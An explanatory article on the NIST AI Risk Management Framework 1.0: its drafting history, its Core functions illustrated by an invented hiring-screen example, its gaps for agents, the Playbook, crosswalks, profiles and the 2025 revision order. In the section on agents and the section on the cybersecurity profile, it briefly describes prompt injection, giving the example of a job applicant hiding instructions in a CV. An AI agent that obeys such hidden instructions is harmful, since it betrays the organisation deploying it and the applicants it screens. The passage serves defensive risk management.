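# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 and its Playbook

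## How Congress ordered the framework and NIST drafted it, 2020 to 2022

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers every sector and every kind of AI system. Its central part, the Core, lists outcomes that an organisation should reach, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems. NIST sorts these outcomes into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which it divides into categories and then subcategories, each of which is a single outcome.

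NIST develops measurements, standards and guidance, but it does not regulate. Its AI mission, set out in a section of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, is to advance "collaborative frameworks" and support technical standards. The section lets NIST's director fund research on audits and benchmarks, produce data sets, sign contracts and take part in standards bodies. It does not give NIST the power to license AI systems or to inspect or fine companies.

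NIST had to write guidance that people would choose to use, and it had done so before. Its Cybersecurity Framework, first published in 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure, lists security outcomes, and each organisation decides how to reach them. NIST modelled the AI RMF on it. The *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), NIST's first outline of the AI RMF, describes a structure similar to those of the agency's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks and repeats that the core of such a framework "is not a checklist of actions to perform".

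### What the 2020 Act required

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it folded into that year's defence authorisation act, Public Law 116-283. The larger act passed over a presidential veto on 1 January 2021, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The mandate itself is short. Within two years of that date the director of NIST "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, together with public and private organisations including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The U.S. Code then sets six requirements. The framework must:

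- provide standards, guidelines, best practices and methods for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks;
- establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness;
- provide case studies of the framework in use;
- align with international standards, as appropriate;
- incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices;
- refrain from requiring any specific technology product or service.

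The requirement for common definitions gave NIST the most trouble. Congress named twelve properties, including explainability, safety, privacy, fairness, bias and "ethics", added "other properties", and left NIST to work out how they relate to one another. Congress also authorised $64 million in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, for the framework and NIST's other AI work under the section. Authorised money cannot be spent until Congress appropriates it separately.

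The US Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM USTPC) told NIST it feared that a voluntary framework would not be enough to create trust in AI systems. NIST could not have acted on this criticism, because the statute called for a voluntary framework.

The framework drew on Congress's instructions and also reflected the AI principles that an executive order set for federal agencies on 3 December 2020.

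### The drafts

NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a web page the agency updated throughout the process, lists a request for information, a concept paper, two drafts and a series of workshops.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper, with comments due by 25 January 2022 |
| 17 March 2022 | First draft, with comments due by 29 April |
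| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop, held online |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft and partial Playbook, with comments due by 29 September |
| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |

More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed to the framework over 18 months, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, the landing page of NIST's online resource centre. NIST also published the feedback online, so anyone can compare it with the drafts and see what changed.

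The concept paper sketched the framework in eight pages, proposing a Core, profiles (versions of the framework fitted to a particular use or sector) and "implementation tiers". A table listed sample categories for each function but left the subcategory column blank. By March 2022 NIST had filled in that column, though the subcategories did not yet have the individual numbers people now use to cite them.

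NIST had already dropped the tiers by then. In the Cybersecurity Framework, tiers describe how developed an organisation's practices are, from "Partial" to "Adaptive". For AI, NIST meant them to help an organisation judge whether its processes, tools and engineers were sufficient for the risks it faced. In a note in the first draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), NIST said it had left the tiers out and might add them later if people wanted them. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), a group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opposed adding them in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*. They expected the tiers to have little value for many users and worried about confusion with the European Union's draft AI Act, which uses tiers to rank systems by risk. NIST never brought the tiers back, so the framework has no built-in scale on which a company can place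 itself.

NIST's handling of trustworthiness changed more. Its request for information had proposed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI. In October 2021 the agency followed up with a draft paper, NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), meant to clarify the difference between characteristics and principles. The first draft of the framework turned that distinction into three classes:

- **Technical characteristics** were accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience or machine-learning security. Designers control these directly and may be able to measure them with standard tests.
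- **Socio-technical characteristics** were explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias. These need substantial human input, and NIST held that no automated process could yet measure them.
- **Guiding principles** were fairness, accountability and transparency, which NIST treated as broader social norms.

The scheme is hard to apply. NIST classed accuracy as technical, but in the same draft it called the choice of an acceptable accuracy threshold "highly context-dependent". Barrett and colleagues argued that people have to exercise judgement over metrics and thresholds in all three classes, so the boundary between technical and socio-technical was unclear and the categories were perhaps "simply not helpful". They asked NIST, at a minimum, to take a sentence about human judgement that the draft applied only to the socio-technical class and extend it to all three.

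In August NIST dropped the classes. The second draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has a single list of seven characteristics, and the sentence about human judgement applies to all of them. The published version keeps the seven characteristics, with some changes to their wording and order.

NIST also moved the Govern function from last to first in the second draft, and it stayed there. The concept paper and first draft had listed the functions as Map, Measure, Manage, Govern. That order looks odd, because governance means the policies, roles and culture that surround the other work. NIST conceded in the concept paper that Govern could have come first, but said that putting it last would stress that governance has to continue for as long as a system is in use. Readers could just as easily have taken last place for an afterthought. After the move, NIST continued to describe Govern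 as a function that runs through the other three.

NIST also changed what the framework covered by redefining AI. In March it defined AI as algorithmic processes that learn from data, which would leave out systems built on hand-written rules. In August it adapted a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development: a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives". NIST dropped "human-defined" from the final text. It had also promised a "Practice Guide" as a third part of the document, but this became a separate online Playbook of suggested actions. In August the Playbook covered only the Govern and Map functions.

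### What the comment letters asked for

In the published framework, NIST says that if an AI system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. This is strong language for voluntary guidance, and the Berkeley researchers seem the most likely to have inspired it.

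The UC Berkeley group listed global catastrophic risks among its main concerns in its September 2021 reply to the request for information. Three months later, NIST's concept paper included a passage on catastrophic risks to society. The passage called for attention to the combined risk from unlikely but very harmful effects, and to "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", meaning whether such systems do what people intend. ACM USTPC endorsed the part about unlikely but very harmful effects. NIST then left the passage out of the first draft.

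Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to restore the old passage in a letter dated 28 April 2022. They wrote that models such as GPT-3 could serve many sectors at once, so one flaw might cause simultaneous failures in several high-stakes uses. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, made the same request on 29 April in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. Both groups pointed out that an existing NIST guide to risk assessment already rated "catastrophic" effects, and suggested putting the passage in the section on the challenges of AI risk management. Others argued along the same lines, including Chaudhari in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*.

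NIST did not restore the passage to that section. In August, the instruction to stop appeared there in almost its final form. In its *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), dated 28 September, the UC Berkeley group welcomed the instruction and asked NIST to keep it. NIST kept it but changed "the highest risk" to "unacceptable negative risk levels" and required impacts to be "significant" as well as imminent.

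The timing is consistent with the letters having had an effect, but the evidence falls well short of showing that Berkeley was the cause. Neither April letter proposed a rule for halting work when catastrophic risks are present. The rule probably developed from NIST's own first draft, which said that where risks are unacceptable, the question is whether anyone should build or deploy the system at all. The Berkeley researchers asked NIST to keep and strengthen those lines, so they may have contributed to the rule. NIST said only that the second draft incorporated feedback, and did not attribute the rule to any letter.

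The UC Berkeley group's influence is much easier to see in other passages. NIST had written in August that organisations "will want to" track emergent risks. In its letter, the group proposed saying instead that risk management efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", and the published text has those words. The group also asked NIST to add "abuse/misuse" to a phrase about unexpected or adversarial use of a model, and the final version reads "use (or abuse or misuse)".

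Schuett and Anderljung wanted misuse to be a separate characteristic and alignment with human values and intentions to be a guiding principle, but the published list of seven characteristics includes neither. They also suggested reviewing the framework about every two years. NIST committed to regular reviews but expects to hold the one with formal outside input by 2028.

Industry's requests were often more modest, and NIST took up many of them. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, commented at every stage. Its letter on the second draft made twelve numbered recommendations for the framework, some with several parts. The table compares seven of its requests with what NIST published.

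| ITI's request | Outcome in January 2023 |
|---|---|
| A separate Respond function for incidents and failures | NIST kept four functions |
| An acknowledgement that industry lacks agreed ways to measure AI risk | Included, in nearly ITI's words |
| A statement that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high | Included, but changed to "either a high or low risk" |
| A distinction between systems that affect people and those that do not | Included, with a warning that the latter can still have social or safety effects downstream |
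| Comparison of AI with the human work it replaces | Included, with a caveat that such baselines are hard to systematise |
| Criteria for judging how risky a given use is | Not included; organisations set their own tolerance where no guidelines exist |
| A roadmap of unsettled questions | Published alongside the framework |

NIST's change to the statement about measurement was short but important. ITI worried that regulators or companies might treat missing data as a reason to halt a technology. By adding "or low", NIST also made clear that developers can't dismiss a risk just because nobody has measured it.

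In comments on NIST's first draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade questioned the advice to fold AI risk into an organisation's general risk management. Companies build those programmes to catch risks to themselves, he observed, so the programmes would tend to protect company assets and processes ahead of users or the public. NIST kept the advice. The final text says that harm can fall on individuals, communities and the environment, but a company that ranks AI harms beside its other business risks still has to decide how much weight to give other people's losses.

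NIST released version 1.0 of the framework 25 days after the two-year mark in the statute. The delay was probably harmless, since Congress had told the director only to "work to develop" a framework by then. The lack of the required case studies was a more substantial gap. NIST had said in the second draft that outside contributors might "eventually" supply them to its online resource centre, and the contents page of the published framework lists none.

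## What the framework published in January 2023 asks an organisation to do

The framework has two parts. In the first, NIST defines risk and describes what makes an AI system trustworthy. The second contains the Core, which lists 72 outcomes. NIST wrote both parts for organisations of any size in any sector, so the wording is general and each organisation has to make most of the hard decisions itself.

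### Risk and the seven characteristics

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. A rare failure can therefore matter as much as a common one if it does far more damage. The framework counts harm to people, companies, society and the environment. NIST gives no formula for combining probability and size, so two firms with identical estimates could rank their risks differently.

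Either part is often hard to estimate. NIST warns that laboratory results may differ from results in real use, and that some risks stay hidden early in a system's life and grow later. A company that buys a model may also be unable to find out how the developer measured its risks.

To reduce these risks, NIST wants organisations to build and choose systems with seven characteristics.

| Characteristic | What it means |
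|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and it goes on doing it without failure under expected conditions |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | The system resists attack and unauthorised access, and withstands or recovers from unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system that suits their role, and someone answers for its outcomes |
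| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with bias from data and algorithms, from institutions and from human judgement |

NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws them as the base of its diagram of the characteristics. A program that sorted job applicants at random, for example, would treat every group alike and need no personal data, but no employer should use it because it can't pick out good candidates. NIST also considers an accurate but opaque system undesirable, so validity alone isn't sufficient. The diagram shows accountability and transparency as a bar alongside all the other characteristics, since it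 is hard to tell whether an opaque system is fair or secure.

The characteristics can also conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. An engineer can measure how much accuracy is lost, but deciding how much loss is acceptable requires a judgement about whose interests count and by how much. NIST says the answer depends on "the values at play in the relevant context", and asks organisations to make these choices openly and justify them. It wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy, but gives none of them a veto.

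### The Core

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, clear responsibilities and a culture of managing risk |
| Map | 5 | 18 | A record of one system's purpose, setting and likely impacts |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Test results, and methods for tracking risks over time |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | A decision on whether to proceed, and plans for treating and monitoring risks |

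Subcategories are numbered, so MEASURE 2.11 is the eleventh subcategory in Measure's second category. NIST words each one as a condition that holds once the organisation has done the work. An organisation can adopt all 72 or only some. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, move on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and revisit earlier functions as they learn more.

### An invented example: a hiring screen

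Suppose a firm wants software to decide which job applicants its recruiters should interview. The firm and all its figures are invented.

**Govern** puts in place the people and rules that the other functions depend on. Under GOVERN 1.6, "mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", because a firm can't assess a system it has lost track of. The firm therefore enters the screen in its inventory. Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks", so the firm makes its chief operating officer answerable for the screen. Its lawyers list the employment laws that apply (GOVERN 1.1). Because the screen affects people's livelihoods, the firm's policy calls for a full assessment (GOVERN 1.3).

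**Map** applies those policies to one system in one setting. The firm writes down the screen's purpose, its users and the laws and norms around it (MAP 1.1). It then applies the framework's definition of risk by estimating the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact" (MAP 5.1), and judges that unequal pass rates between groups are likely and serious. MAP 1.5 reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The firm sets a floor of 0.80, meaning that the lower group's pass rate must be at least 0.80 times the other group's.

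NIST expects an organisation to know enough after the Map function to make an "initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The firm could stop here if, for instance, recruiters could do the job just as well by reading a short application form, but it decides to run a trial. Its testers use the list of impacts and the floor to decide what to look for.

In **Measure**, the firm tests for the risks it identified in Map. Under MEASURE 1.1, it starts with the most significant risks and records any that it "will not – or cannot –" measure. Under MEASURE 1.3, it involves assessors who did not build the system. In the trial, the screen passes 180 of 600 applicants in group A (30%) and 80 of 400 in group B (20%), a ratio of 0.67. To reach the floor, it would have needed to pass 96 people from group B, 16 more than it did. The testers record this under MEASURE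 2.11, where fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". They also need evidence that the people who pass are better at the job (MEASURE 2.5), because pass rates don't measure validity.

In **Manage**, the firm uses these results to decide what to do. MANAGE 1.1 is a second go/no-go decision, in which the firm determines whether the screen achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". Because the ratio is 0.67, the firm holds the screen back. MANAGE 1.3 lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a risk, and the firm chooses to mitigate. Its engineers find that the screen marks applicants down for career breaks, which are more common in group B, and they remove that rule. In a second trial with the same numbers of applicants, group A still passes at 30% and group B passes at 27%, or 108 people, which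 raises the ratio to 0.90. The testers repeat the validity check, since the change could have made the screen worse at finding good candidates. The firm then returns to MANAGE 1.1 and deploys the screen.

A gap of three percentage points remains. If group B had passed at group A's rate, 12 more of its members would have got through. Under MANAGE 1.4, the firm documents such residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". NIST defines end users as the people who use a system, here the recruiters, so the wording does not cover rejected applicants, even though NIST acknowledges in the first part of the framework that residual risk also affects them. A careful firm would document the risk to applicants anyway.

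MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results don't fit its intended use. The firm gives a named manager the power to switch the screen off if the ratio drops below 0.80 in live use, and recruiters then read applications themselves. Applicants can appeal (MEASURE 3.3), and the firm uses their appeals and the live pass rates in the next round of Map and Measure.

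### The missing threshold

Suppose a second firm builds the same screen and sets its floor at 0.60. The unfixed version meets that floor, because only 72 people from group B would have to pass and 80 did. This firm could document the ratio of 0.67, deploy the screen and still say that it follows the framework. Nothing in the Core rules this out, because NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation.

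*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues in general terms that, without thresholds or decision rules, an organisation can comply fully and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates.

The objection is stronger for fairness than for safety. Under MEASURE 2.6 an organisation demonstrates that its system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and under MEASURE 2.5 it demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable. It only has to evaluate or examine fairness, privacy and security, and document what it finds. The second firm could even leave out MEASURE 2.11, since users may select among the subcategories.

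NIST's reply is in the list of attributes that guided its work, under which the framework should be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and suit any AI technology, sector or legal regime. A ratio of 0.80 makes sense for a hiring screen but is meaningless for a model that improves video compression, which is one of NIST's examples of a system that may need no human oversight. A single number for every system would be arbitrary, and NIST would have to write rules for every industry if it set a separate number for each use. The aviation comparison is also a little unfair, since an airworthiness certificate covers one kind of product and comes from a regulator with legal powers that NIST doesn't have.

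This is a good reason not to set a universal threshold, but a weaker one for giving organisations so little help in choosing their own. NIST tells them to follow existing regulations and guidelines on risk tolerance, so if employment law set a stricter test than 0.60, the second firm should use that test. Where no guidelines exist, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance", but NIST doesn't explain what would make a tolerance unreasonable. It concedes that while such questions stay open, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts.

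If the second firm follows MAP 1.5, it must at least write its floor down. A director, a customer or a court could then ask why it chose 0.60. This benefit is modest because no subcategory calls for the firm to publish the figure.

NIST does set one limit on what an organisation may tolerate: work should stop while a system's risks are unacceptable. Its examples are catastrophic risks, significant negative impacts that are imminent, and severe harms that are already happening. On a natural reading, a company can't escape this rule by declaring a very high tolerance, because NIST itself classes these three situations as unacceptable.

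The rule still depends on the company's judgement, because NIST does not define "significant", "severe" or "catastrophic". Without the fix, the screen would pass 40 fewer people from group B than if it passed them at group A's rate. The two firms would dispute whether losing the chance of an interview is a severe harm. NIST put the rule in the first part of the document and did not repeat it in any subcategory. MANAGE 1.1 covers the decision whether to proceed but doesn't list the three situations, so a team working only from the Core could miss them.

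### General-purpose models and agents

The Map function is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which customers adapt to many different tasks, than to a hiring screen, which has one purpose that the firm can write down. MAP 1.1 covers intended purposes and the settings where people will use the system, MAP 3.3 covers the scope of its application, and MEASURE 2.3 calls for tests in conditions similar to actual use. The developer of a general-purpose model could list hundreds of uses and still leave out one that goes wrong.

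In January 2023, NIST noted that developers often lack information about how others may use their systems, and warned that failures are harder to predict when they come from the "emergent properties of large-scale pre-trained models", meaning abilities or behaviours that appear without anyone having designed them. The Core has useful outcomes for companies that build on someone else's model, such as monitoring the model as part of regular maintenance (MANAGE 3.2) and keeping contingency plans in case a supplier's high-risk system fails (GOVERN 6.2). It has much less that is specific to the model's developer. NIST filled some of this gap in July 2024 with its Generative AI Profile, which, by the count in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), covers twelve risk areas and proposes more than two hundred actions.

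The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by researchers at UC Berkeley, shows how a developer could add the missing thresholds without rewriting the Core. Under MAP 1.5, it advises developers to set policies on unacceptable-risk thresholds, in numbers or in words, and cites NIST's rule on ceasing development as part of the basis. For models that may have unknown emergent properties, it suggests a "margin of safety", so that the developer acts before a model reaches the threshold.

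The framework applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web browsers and email, but it has no separate treatment of them. They are covered because NIST's definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy". Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, call the framework "structurally inadequate" for auditing agents. They argue that NIST wrongly treats autonomy as a sliding scale, and that an agent is a different kind of system, in which a model repeatedly acts through its tools and observes the result. They also argue that NIST relies too heavily on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which they describe as checking a fixed output against a known baseline. An agent may take a different route each time, so there may be no such baseline.

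NIST extends test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) into operation, where it includes tracking incidents and detecting emergent properties. The subcategory MEASURE 2.4 adds monitoring of a system's behaviour in production.

Other critics disagree with Osmond and Jego about autonomy. In February 2026 Madkour, Newman and colleagues at UC Berkeley published an extension of the framework for agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), they sort agents into six levels of autonomy and want oversight to increase with the degree of agency. A scale seems useful because an agent that sends emails unchecked needs closer control than one that drafts them for a person to approve, even if both run in the same loop. The Berkeley group is also milder in its criticism, finding that approaches centred on models largely apply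 to agents but may be insufficient for tool access and for coordination among several agents.

The more convincing complaint is that NIST names outcomes without supplying agent-specific methods for them. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) points to the lack of metrics for safe tool use, collusion between agents and resistance to prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, as an applicant could do in a CV. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the four functions provide a vocabulary but don't explain how to manage a failure of coordination between agents. It also criticises the framework for assuming that risks come as separate, identifiable events.

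That last criticism applies to the definition of risk, which starts from the probability of "an event". Suppose the first firm replaces its screen with an agent that searches for candidates, ranks them and invites some to interview. If group B passes each of the three steps at 0.90 times group A's rate, every step clears the 0.80 floor, but the combined ratio is 0.73, which is below it. The firm would find this under MEASURE 2.11 if it measured the final outcome, but it could also test each step separately and believe it had finished.

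*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that a version of the framework for agents begin with explicit limits on what an agent may do on its own. Assessors would then examine the whole sequence of actions, including how the agent revises its plans, selects tools and changes its environment. The limits would fit under an existing subcategory, MAP 3.5 on human oversight, and the assessment under another, MEASURE 2.4, but for now an organisation that reads only the 2023 text has to work this out for itself.

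## The Playbook, crosswalks, profiles and revision since 2023

NIST supplements the 2023 text with the Playbook, which suggests actions for each subcategory. The agency also lists crosswalks, which match the framework to other standards, and has finished one profile, on generative AI. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework itself, but NIST does not appear to have released a draft as of early December 2026.

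### Inside a Playbook entry

A Playbook entry consists of an explanation, suggested actions, questions to document and references. GOVERN 1.6, on keeping an inventory of AI systems, is a typical example. *Govern*, NIST's Playbook page for that function, describes an inventory as an orderly store of material about an organisation's AI systems, which may include system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of the people responsible. A good inventory lets an organisation answer questions about one model, such as when it was last refreshed, or about all of them, such as how many are in use. NIST warns that a partial inventory may not be as valuable as a full one.

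The entry has four suggested actions, and each is to establish a policy. The policies should cover:

- how the organisation creates and maintains the inventory;
- which person or team looks after it;
- which systems go in, preferably all of them but at least the high-risk ones;
- what the organisation records about each system.

The Playbook then lists three questions an organisation can answer in its documentation: who maintains the inventory, how the organisation collects, stores and secures data, and how often it should check that a system is still accurate and unbiased. To help answer them, NIST points to an accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office and an ethics framework from the US intelligence agencies. As references, the Playbook cites an engineering standard on verification, a bank regulator's handbook with a passage on model inventories, and an open-source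 tool for keeping track of models.

The hiring firm from the earlier example could build a decent inventory from this. It would get less help finding systems that staff had started using without telling anyone, which may be the hardest part of the job in a large company. The editing is also uneven. The question about data is only loosely related to inventories, and under GOVERN 1.1 NIST repeats two questions almost word for word.

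The Playbook is more specific than the framework in places. The 2023 framework has no formula for combining probability and consequences, but the Playbook's entry for GOVERN 1.3 describes a typical approach, which multiplies impact by likelihood and places the score on a scale such as red, amber and green. This formula can give very different risks the same score. If a firm rates each factor from one to five, a trivial error that happens every day (1 × 5) and a disaster that almost never happens (5 × 1) both score 5. A firm that ranked the two equally could overlook the catastrophic risks that NIST says should halt a project.

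NIST also suggests, under GOVERN 1.4, that organisations set policies on publishing their impact assessments, audits and test results. No subcategory in the Framework itself includes this. NIST lets organisations choose which of the Playbook's suggestions to use, so a firm can ignore this one.

### Has NIST kept the Playbook up to date?

NIST promised to update the Playbook "approximately twice per year", but its *Playbook Audit Log* shows that it kept this pace only at the start.

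| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Partial draft, covering Govern and Map |
| October 2022 | PDF downloads and a search function |
| January 2023 | Revised Govern and Map, and the first Measure and Manage entries |
| March 2023 | Changes to the suggested actions for 19 subcategories, plus new explanations, questions and references |
| August 2023 | Search tags, formatting, a crosswalk section and a PDF of the whole Playbook |

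NIST calls the version it announced on 30 March 2023 the first complete one. The August 2023 changes affected how people find and read the advice but not the advice itself, and the log has no later entry. NIST has therefore not changed its suggestions for more than three and a half years. They predate the Generative AI Profile by 16 months and do not reflect the actions in it. NIST now plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework.

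### What a crosswalk shows

Crosswalks show a company that already follows another standard how much of that work counts towards the AI RMF. In 2023, NIST listed them first among its priorities for the framework. It has produced some and lists others from the governments of Singapore and Japan, a Korean standards association, industry groups and universities.

Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. In the copy NIST hosts, the row for GOVERN 1.6 matches the inventory of AI systems to five headings in the standard: resource documentation, data resources, tooling resources, system and computing resources, and human resources.

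Suppose the hiring firm has documented all five for its screen. It knows what data the screen uses, which tools its engineers built it with, where it runs and who works on it. Most of that belongs in an inventory entry. But these records wouldn't cover a chatbot that the sales team bought last month, and GOVERN 1.6 is about knowing every system the firm has. Another firm might have a complete list of its systems but no record of the data behind them. The match shows that the two documents address related topics, but an assessor would still have to check each requirement separately.

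Other rows are rougher. GOVERN 5.2 appears twice with different matches. MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance, matches only one clause, which Microsoft labels "Objective" there and "General" in other rows. Microsoft also worked from the final draft of the ISO standard, so anyone relying on the table should compare it with the published text, which ISO sells. Having to buy the standard seems inconsistent with NIST's rule that a listed crosswalk must map to a resource anyone can use online for free.

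NIST's own crosswalk to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, is less detailed. NIST (2023) matched the whole category GOVERN 1 to 17 items under nine headings, including fairness, security and human oversight. GOVERN 1 has seven subcategories, so readers have to work out which items support each one.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* cautions that listing a crosswalk does not mean either document comprehensively covers the other. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for instance, would not establish that a company had reached the outcomes in the AI RMF, and reaching those outcomes would not earn it the certificate. A crosswalk is most useful for planning, since it shows a company where to look for evidence it may already have.

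### The Generative AI Profile

NIST released the Generative AI Profile, also known as NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. It covers systems that produce text, images and other content. The online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists its twelve risks:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
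| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Material that incites or threatens violence, or encourages self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about it |
| Environmental impacts | The resources that training and running models consume |
| Harmful bias | Worse results for some groups, and outputs that become too uniform |
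| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, or treating it as human |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works |
| Obscene or degrading content | Abusive imagery, including fake sexual images of real people |
| Value chain | Data, models and software from suppliers that a company can't properly vet |

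NIST lists each of the profile's 200 or more actions under a subcategory of the Core and labels the action with the risks it addresses, so a reader can start from a risk and find the relevant actions. For confabulation, for example, NIST suggests evaluating claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods (MEASURE 2.3). It also advises against generalising from narrow or anecdotal tests, and suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during later monitoring (both MEASURE 2.5).

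If the hiring firm used a language model to summarise CVs, the model might credit an applicant with a degree she doesn't have. A recruiter who tried five summaries and liked them would have only anecdotal evidence. To follow the profile, the firm would compare a larger sample of summaries with the original CVs and repeat the check once the system was in use. This guidance is much more practical than the Core's outcome that a system is "valid and reliable". NIST still doesn't suggest how many such errors are acceptable, so the firm has to choose its own threshold here too.

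### Profiles for infrastructure and cybersecurity

NIST has started work on a second profile, for operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and water systems. It announced the project in a *Concept Note* on 7 April 2026. The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific practices for using AI in their computer networks and industrial control systems, and to help them tell developers and suppliers what a trustworthy system must do. NIST invited operators, suppliers, regulators and researchers to give feedback through a mailing list and a planned Slack channel.

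Sector profiles are a natural place for the thresholds that the framework lacks, such as a limit on how often an AI system may misjudge the load on a power grid. NIST has promised practices and a way to communicate requirements, but its announcement does not mention numerical limits. At the end of September 2026, NIST's website still listed the project as a concept note, and no draft profile appears to have followed by December.

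The Cyber SI Profile, which NIST originally called the Cyber AI Profile, is easy to confuse with these two because it is also a NIST profile about AI. It belongs to the Cybersecurity Framework, so it does not use the AI RMF's Govern, Map, Measure and Manage outcomes. It covers securing an organisation's AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI (NIST, 2026). The profile would be relevant if a job applicant hid instructions in a CV to fool the hiring firm's software, while unequal pass rates between groups would be a matter for the AI RMF. KPMG (2026) reports that NIST expects organisations to use the profile and the two frameworks together.

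The cybersecurity profile is further along than the infrastructure one. According to the National Law Review, NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and will next release an initial public draft. In April and May, NIST held three online working sessions on the profile's contents, technical detail and usability. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

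### What the White House told NIST to change

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, told NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". None of the framework's 72 subcategories contains the word "misinformation" or "climate", and neither does NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). However, the Core contains several passages on diversity, and some on the environment that NIST might cut if it reads the instruction broadly.

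| Passage in the Core | Wording | Is it a target? |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3 | "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" | Yes, almost word for word |
| GOVERN 3.1 | A "diverse team", with demographics among the examples | Very likely |
| MAP 1.2 | People who "reflect demographic diversity" help establish the context | Very likely |
| MEASURE 2.12 | "Environmental impact and sustainability" of training and managing models | Only on a broad reading |
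| MAP 1.1 | Impacts on "society, and the planet" | Only on a broad reading |
| MEASURE 2.11 | "Fairness and bias" | Not on the wording alone |

The companion documents contain further references. The Playbook includes a question under GOVERN 1.2 about how far a model's outputs "foster public trust and equity". NIST discusses misinformation in the Generative AI Profile, under information integrity, so the first item on the White House's list applies more to the profile than to the Core. The Action Plan doesn't name the profile. NIST could reasonably treat it as part of the framework, since its full title begins with the framework's name, or leave it unchanged.

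The White House put the instruction in a part of the Action Plan about protecting free speech and American values, and argued that AI should reflect facts rather than social agendas. The argument has some force for misinformation, because officials and companies often disagree about what is false, and even voluntary federal guidance might encourage a company to suppress lawful speech. But generative AI also produces fake quotations, invented court cases and voices cloned for fraud, and companies need a way to discuss them. NIST could probably keep most of the profile's advice on these problems by describing the false content without using the word "misinformation".

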